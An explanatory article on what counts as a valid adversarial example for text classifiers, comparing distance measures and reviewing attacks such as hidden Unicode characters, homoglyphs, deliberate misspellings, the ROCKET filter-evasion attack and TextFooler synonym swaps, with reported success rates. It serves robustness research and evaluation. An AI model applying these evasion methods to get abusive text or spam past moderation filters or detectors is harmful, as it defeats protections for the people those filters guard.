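# What counts as a valid adversarial example for text

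## Why the image definition does not carry over to text

An adversarial example is an input made or chosen to make a machine-learning model err. The idea became prominent through image classifiers, models that sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "dog". Researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture it had handled correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They soon tried the same with text, changing a few words of a film review or a news story and checking whether the model's prediction changed. Researchers use these tests to measure how robust a language model is, and developers also train models on the altered texts, hoping to make them more robust.

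Deciding what counts as a successful adversarial example is harder for text than for images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no consistent definition in the literature and adopted a broad one that covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Most work on images relied on a narrower definition based on distance from the original image. Much of the argument about text is over what should replace that distance.

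### A small distance in place of a human judge

Let x be an original image, y its correct label (the answer a competent human judge would give) and f the model, and suppose the model is right about the original, so that f(x) = y. An altered image x′ is then an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

An image is a list of numbers, so researchers can subtract x from x′ and measure the size of the difference, usually with a p-norm. The max norm is the largest change to any single number, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. The threshold ε (epsilon) limits how much the attacker may change the image. *Parseval Networks* (2017) states the same definition as a search for the image within ε of the original that has the greatest loss, the numerical penalty for a wrong prediction.

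Neither condition mentions the correct label of x′. The label y belongs to the original image, and the definition applies it to the altered image because the distance between them is small. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) acknowledged this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where they described training a model on altered images as replacing the human labeller with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

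For a small enough ε the copying is safe. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, and Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond to changes finer than that. Their best-known altered photograph used an ε of 0.007, about the size of the smallest bit. For handwritten digits they used an ε as high as 0.25, which is plainly visible, and justified it on the grounds that the pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the digits. So even within one paper, ε was justified in two different ways, first because the change is too fine to register and then because the reader's answer stays the same.

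Even for images, distance is only a rough proxy for human judgments of similarity. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) states that a human oracle would ideally judge whether two images have similar content, and uses the region within ε as a stand-in for that oracle. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one in any p-norm. Raising ε to allow such shifts does not help, because the images at a given distance from the original include some that look obviously different from it and some that take a long time to tell apart from it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that, conversely, a change with a small norm can sometimes alter much of what people see.

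Still, anyone worried about that second failure can shrink ε. The definition will then exclude many altered images that people would accept as unchanged, but it will rarely admit one whose label is different, a guarantee that text lacks.

### Text has no harmless smallest step

Text consists of discrete symbols. An attacker cannot change a letter by 1/255 of a letter; the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole character. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, draw two further contrasts with images. Readers easily notice changed characters and words, and a small change can alter what the text means. Deleting a negation reverses the sentiment of a sentence, whereas no change to a few individual pixels turns a cat into another animal. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial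 Examples in Natural Language*, conclude that the idea of an indistinguishable change has no clear counterpart in text, since two different sequences are never entirely indistinguishable. (Characters that look identical on screen are an exception.)

For images, a tiny limit ε on pixel changes keeps the correct label the same. No limit above zero on the number of edits can do this for text, because changing one letter, the smallest possible edit, can reverse a sentence's meaning. For example, one substitution turns "This film is now worth seeing" into "This film is not worth seeing."

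This matters for certificates, the strongest kind of robustness claim. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents a method that can prove, for a given text and number k, that no series of k or fewer character edits changes a classifier's prediction. On a set of news stories, the method certified correct predictions for 38.80% of texts at one edit and 13.93% at two. The topic of a news story rarely depends on one letter, so the guarantee is probably useful there. For the sentence about the film, a certificate at one edit would guarantee that the classifier gives "now worth seeing" and "not worth seeing" the same label, so it would get one of them wrong.

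### Three distances on one sentence

Researchers have nonetheless tried to find a distance for text, and three candidates recur. They can be tested on a film-review sentence that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) use in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*: "It ranks among Williams' best screen work." The paper changes "best" to "top", which keeps the praise, and to "worst", which reverses it. A third version, added here, rewrites the whole sentence but keeps the verdict: "Williams has seldom been better on film than he is here." A usable distance would place "top" and the rewrite close to the original and "worst" far away.

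The simplest candidate for a distance between texts is the number of edits. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. Turning "best" into "worst" takes three edits (replace b with w, replace e with o, insert r), while turning it into "top" takes four, so "worst" is closer to the original than the synonym is, even though it reverses the meaning. Counting whole words produces a tie, since each version changes one word in seven. The rewrite needs eleven word edits, and any threshold that allows it also allows "worst", along with almost any other seven-word sentence.

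A second approach measures how far apart the swapped words lie as vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from the contexts in which a word occurs, on the assumption that words with similar contexts have similar meanings. For two vectors p and q one can take the ordinary Euclidean distance, or the cosine similarity

cos(p, q) = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σ pᵢ² · √Σ qᵢ²),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The trouble is that opposites share their contexts too. "Best" and "worst" both fit before "film of the year", so ordinary word vectors tend to place them near each other. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) describes a repair, which adjusts existing vectors with one term that pushes known antonyms apart and another that pulls known synonyms together. Many attacks on text classifiers rely on vectors of this adjusted kind.

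The repair deals with "worst" if the pair is on the list of antonyms, but it doesn't account for context. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives the example of "the whole race of human kind", where "competition" is the wrong substitute for "race", although it is a fair synonym in general. The rewrite of the review also remains far from the original, because its meaning depends on "seldom" and "better" together and the original has no word close to "seldom". Word mover's distance compares whole texts by measuring how far the words of one must travel to reach the words of the other, but it ignores word order. "The film is good, not bad" and "The film is bad, not good" contain the same words, so the distance between them is zero.

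The remaining candidate, sentence-encoder similarity, looks the most promising because it takes in the whole sentence. A sentence encoder turns a sentence into one vector, and the cosine between two such vectors measures how similar the sentences are. Many attacks accept an altered text only if this score exceeds a threshold. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used nine encoders to compare the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that human raters had scored at 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight encoders scored the negation as more similar than the paraphrase (0.94 against 0.82 in one case), and the ninth scored them equal. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96,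 and that negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98.

These examples are single sentences, and the encoders did better in Cao's larger comparison. Among pairs that people had rated as very similar, the encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. Among pairs rated roughly similar, the negation was closer about half the time. A similarity threshold is supposed to guarantee the label of each text an attack produces, so an error rate of nearly a quarter on the easiest cases is high.

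Frias (2026) offers an explanation in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but restate it faithfully by replacing most of the words. In the sentence pairs Frias collected, reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, while faithful rewrites shared about 6%. An encoder that is sensitive to wording will therefore tend to place reversals closer to the original than rewrites. For example, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and the same instruction beginning with "Administer" had a similarity score of 0.9608. Across nine encoder set-ups and twenty original sentences, the reversal moved the vector less than the rewrite did in all 180 comparisons. When Frias held the shared vocabulary constant, the pattern mostly disappeared, and the two best encoders distinguished reversals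 from paraphrases fairly well. The collection is small, with ten pairs for each condition, but the results suggest that the vectors contain information about meaning, which differences in wording outweigh in the raw score. The film review would probably show the same ordering, with the "worst" version much closer to the original than the rewrite.

All three candidates accept some invalid examples and reject some valid ones in ordinary English, yet they remain in use. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) judges the quality of its altered texts partly by the share of words changed and the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors, on the grounds that adversarial texts should be imperceptible to humans.

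### When the model was right after all

If no distance can guarantee that the label is unchanged, the definition has to refer directly to the altered input's correct label. When the model classified the original correctly, altered versions differ in whether the correct label stays the same and whether the model's prediction does. Edits to the review sentence give an example of each of the four combinations.

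| Correct label | Prediction | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "top", model still predicts positive | Model correct |
| Same | Changed | "top", model now predicts negative | Error: fickle adversarial example |
| Changed | Same | "worst", model still predicts positive | Error: obstinate adversarial example |
| Changed | Changed | "worst", model now predicts negative | Model correct |

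The names "fickle" and "obstinate" come from Chen and colleagues, who write the correct label as the output of a labelling oracle O. A fickle example x′ satisfies f(x′) ≠ f(x) and O(x′) = O(x). An obstinate one satisfies f(x′) = f(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x). In both cases x′ must also come from a set of edits that the attacker may make, such as synonym swaps. The image definition covers only fickle examples, and an obstinate example can lie closer to the original than a fickle one does, as "worst" lies closer than "top" in character edits. Researchers do not agree that both errors count. Zhou and colleagues record the obstinate case as a misclassification and yet deny that it is a successful attack, because the altered text no longer means what the original meant. (With more than two classes there is one further possibility: the label and the prediction both change, but to different classes, and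 the model is wrong.)

The image definition causes serious errors in the case shown in the last row of the table. An attack program can't tell whether the correct label has changed. It reports a success whenever the prediction has changed and some similarity score is high enough. If the correct label has changed along with the prediction, the program counts a correct answer as an error. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Given "Two bearded men sit side by side", the model correctly predicted that "Two men are sitting down" follows. The attack changed the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly changed its prediction to a contradiction. The sentence encoder still scored the two versions of the second sentence as similar enough, so a standard attack would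 have recorded a flaw in the model. Morris argues that the flaw is in the encoder.

How often an alteration changes the correct label depends on the attack and on who is judging. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label the sentiment of altered film reviews, each of which had changed the prediction of BERT, a widely used language model. On short reviews, the volunteers gave the original label only 62.8% to 70.4% of the time, depending on which of five attacks had produced the text. Because there were only two possible labels, a volunteer who departed from the original label agreed with BERT's new prediction. Some of these departures are ordinary noise. GPT-4o matched the original label on 91.5% of the short reviews before alteration, and the volunteers may have done no better. Even so, a sizeable share of the reported successes seem to be cases where the model correctly followed a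 change in the text's sentiment. On long reviews, the volunteers gave the original label 86.9% to 90.6% of the time for four of the five attacks, probably because a few changed words matter less in a text of two hundred words.

Zhou and colleagues report a far larger gap. The word-swap attack BAE had a reported attack success rate of 99.6%, which is the share of correctly handled inputs for which it found an altered version that it counted as a success. The rate was 11.7% when counting only the altered texts that human judges accepted as keeping the original meaning. But a text can change meaning and keep its label, so the 11.7% figure does not measure how often the model was right.

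### Four requirements that the distance had merged

When a photograph's pixel values change by less than the smallest bit, the change is so small that nobody sees it, the content and the label stay the same, and nobody suspects tampering. A change to a text can meet some of these four conditions and fail others, and each condition has supporters who say a valid adversarial example must meet it.

A change to a text is imperceptible if a reader who compares the two versions sees no difference. Replacing the Latin letter "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks identical in most fonts qualifies, but changing "best" to "top" does not, because anyone who sees both sentences will notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make imperceptible changes, but could not find a compelling example.

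Under meaning preservation, the altered input must mean the same thing as the original, no matter how visible the edit is. Replacing "best" with "top" would be valid, for example. Gilmer and colleagues describe a comparable case in video, where someone illegally streaming a boxing match crops or reframes the picture to evade an automatic copyright filter. Viewers can see the change but do not mind it as long as they can follow the fight.

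Label invariance requires only that both versions have the same correct label. "It ranks among Williams' best stage work" is about theatre instead of film, but it is just as favourable as the original. This edit could therefore pass a test of sentiment even though it would fail a test of meaning.

Non-suspicion requires that a reader who sees only the altered text have no reason to think anyone has tampered with it. Morris and colleagues, who sort such conditions into four categories, illustrate a violation with an altered line of Shakespeare, "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" The line keeps its sense, but the modern "gonna" beside "thee" reveals the change. They add that the standard depends on the setting, since a sentence that would pass in a small child's homework might look odd in an academic paper. An alteration can also meet this condition while changing the correct label.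 If a positive review were altered to read "It ranks among Williams' worst screen work," it would still look like something a critic wrote.

Preserving a text's meaning is usually a stricter requirement than preserving its correct label, so many attacks enforce the first to ensure the second. Morris and colleagues give a case where this fails. Suppose the task is to classify passages as Modern or Early Modern English, and someone changes "why" to "wherefore". The passage's meaning stays the same, but its correct label may now be Early Modern. If so, a model that changes its prediction is correct, but an attack that checks only for preserved meaning would count the change as an error. Whether an edit preserves the correct label depends on the task, which a measure that compares only the two texts cannot take into account.

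## Invisible characters and visible misspellings: must the change go unnoticed?

An attacker can change the characters a computer stores for a text without changing how the words look on the screen. This kind of change meets all four requirements, from imperceptibility to non-suspicion. If imperceptibility is what makes an adversarial example valid, texts altered this way are the clearest cases.

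### One text on the screen, another in storage

A computer stores text as a series of numbers, one for each character, under a standard called Unicode. To display the text, a program looks up each number in a font and draws the matching shape. Unicode has to cover most of the world's scripts, and by 2021 it contained 143,859 characters. Some share a shape with a letter from another alphabet, as the Latin and Cyrillic "a" do. Others have no shape and only control the layout, for example by switching the text direction for a phrase of Hebrew inside an English sentence.

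A language model normally receives text as numbers, not as the shapes a reader sees. A program called a tokenizer cuts the stored characters into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and passes the model a number for each. If one letter of "coward" is Cyrillic, the tokenizer can't find the usual token and uses rare fragments or a placeholder for unknown text instead. An invisible character in the middle of the word has a similar effect because it splits the word in two. The model learned a good deal about "coward" in training but little or nothing about what it now receives.

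*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) calls a change imperceptible if the displayed text stays the same, or if an average reader would not notice the difference in a common font. Besides invisible characters and look-alikes, its attacks use characters that display the text in a different order from how it is stored, and characters that erase their neighbours from the screen but not from the stored text.

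"Bad Characters" tested eight models, three of them commercial services from Google and Microsoft. The tasks were translation, detecting toxic comments, judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding names in a text, and classifying emotions. An automatic search tried up to five hidden changes per text and kept the most damaging ones, using only the model's outputs.

Five changes were usually enough. A toxicity detector rated "You are a coward and a fool" 96.8% toxic before the changes and 8.2% after them. On the sentence-pair task, the attacker picked one of three answers in advance and obtained it up to 80.0% of the time, compared with about 33% with no changes, since one of the three answers is already correct. The attacker succeeded up to 79.2% of the time for emotions and up to 90.2% for names, although the names test counted a success if even one token received the chosen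 label. Invisible characters, however, had no effect on three of the models.

### Misunderstood language or uncleaned input?

Those three exceptions raise a doubt about what the other results show. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the three models were trained on text containing invisible characters, or that their tokenizers discard such characters. If the tokenizers explain the exceptions, whether a model counted as robust depended on how its input was prepared rather than on its command of English.

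A search engine can fail in the same way. In 2021 a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, and the same words with 250 invisible characters added returned none. Most search systems compare the characters in a query with those in the pages they have indexed, so the invisible characters were in effect misspellings, and they would have prevented a match in any program that compares strings.

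In another example, it is unclear whether the model erred at all. Readers saw "Send money to account 1234", but a translation system produced French for "Send money to account 4321". The file stored the digits as 4321, and hidden characters made them display as 1234. The system translated the stored text correctly, so its output counts as an error only because the human judge looks at the displayed text.

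In the most thorough repair they tried, Boucher and colleagues drew each altered text as an image, had character-recognition software read it back, and gave the result to the unchanged translation model. This stopped every attack that used invisible, reordering or deleting characters and most of the attacks that used look-alikes. However, the recognition software sometimes misread ordinary text, which lowered the translation score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%. Stripping out suspect characters is simpler but not always possible. Persian spelling, for example, uses one of the invisible characters, and a complete table of look-alikes would have to cover a large part of Unicode.

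A high attack success rate with hidden characters is therefore good evidence about a whole system, including the software that prepares its input, but poor evidence about how well the model understands language. Security depends on the whole system, and these attacks remain a problem. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible characters and look-alikes survived transmission as text messages and displayed identically on Android phones and iPhones. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that replacing a fifth of the characters with look-alikes, about 60 per text, reduced the detection rate of a detector of machine-written text from 100% to 59%. Replacing more had almost no further effect.

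Large language models are harder to assess. In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024) gave three GPT models, the oldest from June 2023, short programs with descriptions of what they do, and asked whether each description matched its program. The researchers altered between 20% and 100% of each program with the same four kinds of hidden change. All three models did worse, to differing degrees, and their performance fell further as more of the program was altered.

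The correct answer in this test was always "Yes", on the assumption that the altered program still does what its description says. A person reading the screen would think it does, but the software that runs the program also works from the stored characters, and foreign letters in the commands would usually make it fail. A model that answered "No" might have been misled by the characters or might have detected that something was wrong with them, and a one-word answer doesn't show which.

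More recent chatbots seem to do some of the cleaning themselves. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular models recognise many look-alikes and replace them with the ordinary characters. To disguise exam-style questions, the researchers had to search for look-alikes that the models could not identify. They found some, including a version of the digit 7 that people read easily but Google's Gemini did not recognise.

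### Misspellings that readers see through

Accented letters and misspellings are easy to notice, but they rarely stop anyone from understanding a text. They therefore don't meet a requirement that changes be imperceptible, though they usually preserve the text's meaning and correct label.

In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) tested how well people can read text with such changes. Their program gives each character a chosen probability of being replaced by one that looks similar. In the mildest version, it only adds a mark above or below the letter, so "coffee" might become "ĉôffêê". Six people then tried to write out the original sentences. They got 75% of the accented sentences exactly right, compared with 72.5% of unaltered sentences, which suggests that the accents made almost no difference. Even when 80% of the characters were replaced with less similar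 ones, they recovered at least 93% of the text.

The models did much worse. Three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on fell below 60% of their normal performance when 40% of the characters had changed. A classifier of toxic comments held up better on average, losing 30% of its performance only when 90% of the characters had changed. But an attacker can choose which characters to change. Altering the offensive word in one comment reduced its toxicity score from 3.29 to 0.11 on a scale that runs to 6, while altering the word "he" in another comment made little difference.

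The models also did about as badly with accents as with the harder replacements, although readers found accents much easier because "ê" looks almost like "e". The models had no information about what characters look like, so this resemblance didn't help them.

Cleaning the text can undo some of these changes too. When Eger and colleagues replaced each unusual character with the ordinary letter it most resembles, performance on accented text returned almost to normal. The rule worked less well on more varied replacements, and no such rule could repair a misspelling like "fooilsh", whose letters are all ordinary. To repair that, a program has to work out which word the writer meant from the letters and perhaps the rest of the sentence, as people do when they read a badly typed message. Visible misspellings may therefore be a better test of a model's ability to read than invisible characters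 are, even though they fit the standard taken from images less well.

### Attackers who have no need to hide

Many researchers require that the change go unnoticed. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls it "necessary" for an attack to be imperceptible. Zhang and colleagues argue that misspellings make poor attacks on real systems because people and grammar checkers catch them easily, and accept them only for training more robust models. The word "imperceptible" has also taken on a broader meaning. Morris distinguishes visual imperceptibility from a "semantic" kind, which requires only that the meaning stay the same. A synonym swap is imperceptible in this second sense even if any reader could spot it.

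Gilmer and colleagues asked which rules a real attacker has to obey, and they describe five sets. The strictest lets the attacker change a given input only in ways that nobody can detect. The next allows any change that preserves the content. The other three let the attacker create the whole input. One of these requires the input to look genuine, another requires only that it carry some payload, such as working malware, and the last sets no conditions. They demand that anyone who studies one of these rule sets for security reasons describe at least one plausible attacker who is bound by it.

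Whether a change must go unnoticed depends largely on who will see the result. The viewers of the pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side. Someone who posts compromising pictures of another person to harass them has to get past an automatic filter, but the people who see the pictures are neither allies nor opponents, and the victim only has to remain recognisable. Gilmer and colleagues had more trouble finding an attacker who must avoid suspicion. They describe an advertisement with a hidden command that makes a voice assistant unlock a door, but concede that the example applies only if someone is listening and the device does not confirm the command aloud.

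Another reason the strictest rules rarely apply to text is that a person can notice a difference between two versions only if both are available, and the recipient of a spam message has never seen the version without the altered letters. An attacker who worries about that recipient only has to make the message look normal, not make it resemble a particular original. The attacker can do this by using hidden characters or by writing a different message.

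In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in detail that changes to text need not go unnoticed. (They are a different group from Chen, Ji and Evans, who named the fickle and obstinate examples.) Suppose someone wants to post abuse on a website with an automatic filter. The message has to pass the filter and readers have to understand the abuse, but it doesn't matter if they notice that the text has been altered. Chen, Gao and colleagues therefore rank fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and needing few attempts above small changes and good English as goals for an attacker. They show posts from Chinese social media whose writers disguised words with odd characters or surrounded them with irrelevant ones, apparently without trying to hide the changes.

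They then built an attack called ROCKET that imitates such writers with crude letter changes and added harmless words. It uses no information from the filter except whether a message passed. On a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, ROCKET got past a BERT-based filter 72.4% of the time, with about 19 attempts per tweet. TextFooler, a well-known attack that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded 10.4% of the time with 78 attempts. An older letter-level attack, at its strongest setting, succeeded 85.4% of the time, but ROCKET preserved the abuse better. Human judges rated how well the toxic meaning came through on a scale from 0 to 2, and gave ROCKET 1.98, the older attack 1.03 and TextFooler 0.87.

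Any reader would have noticed ROCKET's changes. The tweets averaged 14 words, and the altered versions differed from them by an average of more than a thousand character edits, mostly because of the added words. A simple rule could probably catch that much padding, so the success rate might soon fall once a website's operators noticed. The attack also rarely worked on spam, with success rates of 1.1% and 6.5% on two collections of emails. Chen and colleagues tried it on only one model.

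Another of their results shows why the definition matters in practice. They tested an existing defence meant to detect substituted words and restore the originals. It recovered 85% of TextFooler's successful tweets but only 13% of ROCKET's. Testing it only on neat word swaps like TextFooler's would therefore have greatly overstated how well it is likely to work against abusive users.

### Readers who must not become suspicious

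Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and for some attackers this is more than a secondary concern. A fake product review is useless if shoppers can tell that a computer wrote it. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then persuade its recipient, and security courses teach people to look for errors and clumsy writing. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) use these cases to answer Chen and colleagues in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*. They accept that readers who compare an altered text with its original will usually notice the change, and instead measure how suspicious the text seems to human readers.

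The researchers took film reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly and altered them with four attacks, one that introduces typing errors and three that replace words. Paid online workers read the sentences one at a time and never saw two versions of the same review. They rated each sentence from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The paper reports 3,715 judgments, although the counts it lists for the five ratings add up to 3,015.

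The differences were modest. Unaltered reviews had a mean score of 2.05. The two least suspicious attacks, both word swaps, scored 2.23 and 2.24, just short of a statistically significant difference from the originals. Typing errors scored 2.55 and the word-swap attack BAE 2.68, which are still on the human side of 3, the rating for "uncertain". Readers gave a 4 or 5 to 30% of the reviews with typing errors and to 17% of the unaltered reviews.

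Typing errors did worse than two of the word-swap attacks, which is a little surprising. Tonni and colleagues illustrate graded suspicion with a review that begins "gaced with the kind of social texture", which a reader might put down to a slip of the finger, and a version of the same review in which "american teen comedies" has become "usa childish comedies". But the typing-error attack could misspell up to half the words in a review, and few people type that badly. The instructions also told readers that a computer might have changed some characters, a warning shoppers don't get, and this gave them a reason to treat a misspelling as evidence of tampering.

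Readers' expectations affected the scores. When Tonni and colleagues told another group of readers that most of the sentences had been altered, the mean score for unaltered reviews rose from 2.05 to 2.42. The ranking of the four attacks stayed the same, so the scale is probably more reliable for comparing attacks than for judging whether a single text is suspicious.

Readers often disagreed. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three chose the same number for only 43 of them. The level of suspicion also depends on which ratings count as suspicion. Tonni and colleagues note that if every rating above 1 counts, readers suspected 71% of the altered texts, fairly close to the 60% that Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy found with a yes-or-no question in their survey of 378 readers. The two studies differ much more on unaltered texts, though. By the same count, readers suspected 61% of the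 unaltered reviews, against 21% in the survey.

Raters use the scale to judge whether a computer altered the text, which is not always what the attacker's audience cares about. It is close to what matters for a fake review, but the recipient of a phishing email may feel sure that a person typed it, mistakes included, and distrust it for that reason. Tonni and colleagues also trained a program to predict the ratings and used it to steer attacks towards less suspicious wording. Because the program learned what looks computer-altered in film reviews, a phishing attack would need one trained on ratings that answer a different question.

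## Synonym swaps and the test of same meaning

Synonym-swap attacks visibly change a text but are meant to preserve its meaning. They run automatically on thousands of texts, so a program has to check whether each swap has kept the meaning, usually by comparing a similarity score with a threshold. The threshold researchers choose largely determines how fragile a model appears.

### How TextFooler picks its words

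Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known of these attacks, TextFooler, in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs no access to the inside of the model, only its predictions and its confidence in each label. An altered text x′ counts as a valid adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε is now the lowest similarity allowed. This is the image definition with a minimum similarity in place of a maximum distance, and again neither condition mentions the correct label of x′.

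TextFooler begins by ranking the words of the original by importance. It deletes each word w in turn and measures how far the model's confidence F in the correct label y falls:

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w).

If the deletion alone changes the prediction, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. The program skips common function words such as "the".

It then takes the most important word and looks up its 50 nearest neighbours among the adjusted word vectors described earlier, in which known antonyms lie far apart. It drops neighbours that are a different part of speech or whose cosine similarity to the original word is below the paper's threshold of 0.7. It puts each remaining candidate into the text, and a sentence encoder scores the result for similarity. Candidates that score above ε go to the model. If any change the prediction, TextFooler keeps the one of those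 with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

On short film reviews, this procedure reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six. The attack success rate was 86.6%, counting only reviews that BERT had originally classified correctly. Much of the drop depended on the ranking, since accuracy fell only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random.

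Some of the altered texts are good. In an attack on an older kind of neural network, TextFooler started with the negative review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the model's prediction changed to positive. The new wording is a little stiff, but it means the same thing and is just as negative.

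Some synonym swaps change a sentence's meaning. Morris and colleagues found an attack on BERT that started from "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride." TextFooler changed the ending to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its prediction from positive to negative, which counted as a success for the attack. But "baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms, so the new prediction is probably right, though the altered sentence may not make enough sense to have a correct label.

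Jin and colleagues acknowledge that swapping in a similar word can change the correct answer. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not.

### Similar texts and texts with the same meaning

To check the quality of TextFooler's output, Jin and colleagues asked people whether each altered text was similar to its original (scored 1), dissimilar (0) or in between (0.5). The average score for film reviews was 0.91. Morris and colleagues object to the question. A rater can truthfully call two sentences similar if they differ by one word out of twenty, even if that word reverses the meaning.

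Their alternative starts from a more explicit definition. A successful adversarial example is an altered text that achieves the attacker's goal, such as any wrong prediction or one particular wrong prediction, and also satisfies a set of constraints. They sort the constraints into four categories and show how the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" could violate each:

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that violates it |
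|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | Few characters differ | "5umm3r's day", with other heavy misspellings |
| Non-suspicion | The text does not look altered | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Which constraints apply depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker, for example, needs the essay to be grammatical. Researchers generally claim that synonym attacks satisfy all four constraints.

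Morris and colleagues tested that claim on TextFooler and on an older genetic-algorithm attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which repeatedly combines and mutates the most promising altered texts. For each pair of texts, ten people saw the original beside the altered version, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed a mean of 4 ("agree") as the minimum for preserved meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

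The difference between 0.91 and 3.28 may not be due to the wording alone, because the two studies used different raters and mostly different texts, and the reviews behind the 0.91 came from an attack on a different model. A mean of 3.28 also doesn't show how many individual texts would meet the threshold. Still, the raters averaged close to "not sure" on texts that the attack had counted as having the same meaning, so its automatic checks were evidently too weak.

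### How the success rate depends on the threshold

Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that matched people's judgments. They asked raters whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement at 0.9. For whole texts, they compared thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where raters on average agreed that the meaning was the same. This threshold is not directly comparable with TextFooler's, because they used a different sentence encoder. They also added a grammar checker, which had little effect on the success rate, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged.

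| Texts | Success, original settings | Success, strict settings | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews from Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs from image captions | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Sentence pairs from mixed sources | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

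The altered texts were also harder to spot under the strict settings. Raters asked whether a short review was real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time with the original settings and 58.8% with the strict ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The word threshold caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. The strict attack would have succeeded on 52.9% of short film reviews without the word threshold, and on 28.7% without the sentence threshold.

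BERT was the same kind of model in both columns, so neither 86.6% nor 10.6% describes its robustness unless the constraint is stated alongside. The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler beat the genetic attack, by 95.8% to 70.0% on the caption sentences, for example. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods identical constraints, the genetic search did slightly better, by 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict settings and by 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose ones. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from looser constraints. (Its texts nevertheless received the higher meaning ratings, so a looser threshold on word vectors does not always produce worse texts.)

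The threshold published in a paper may differ from the one its program applied. According to comments in the code of TextAttack, a software library that reconstructs published attacks, TextFooler's released program used a word threshold of 0.5 instead of the 0.7 in the paper. The program also contained a mathematical error that made the sentence check stricter than its stated threshold. TextAttack's reconstruction skips the sentence check for texts of fewer than 15 words, although the caption sentences average eight.

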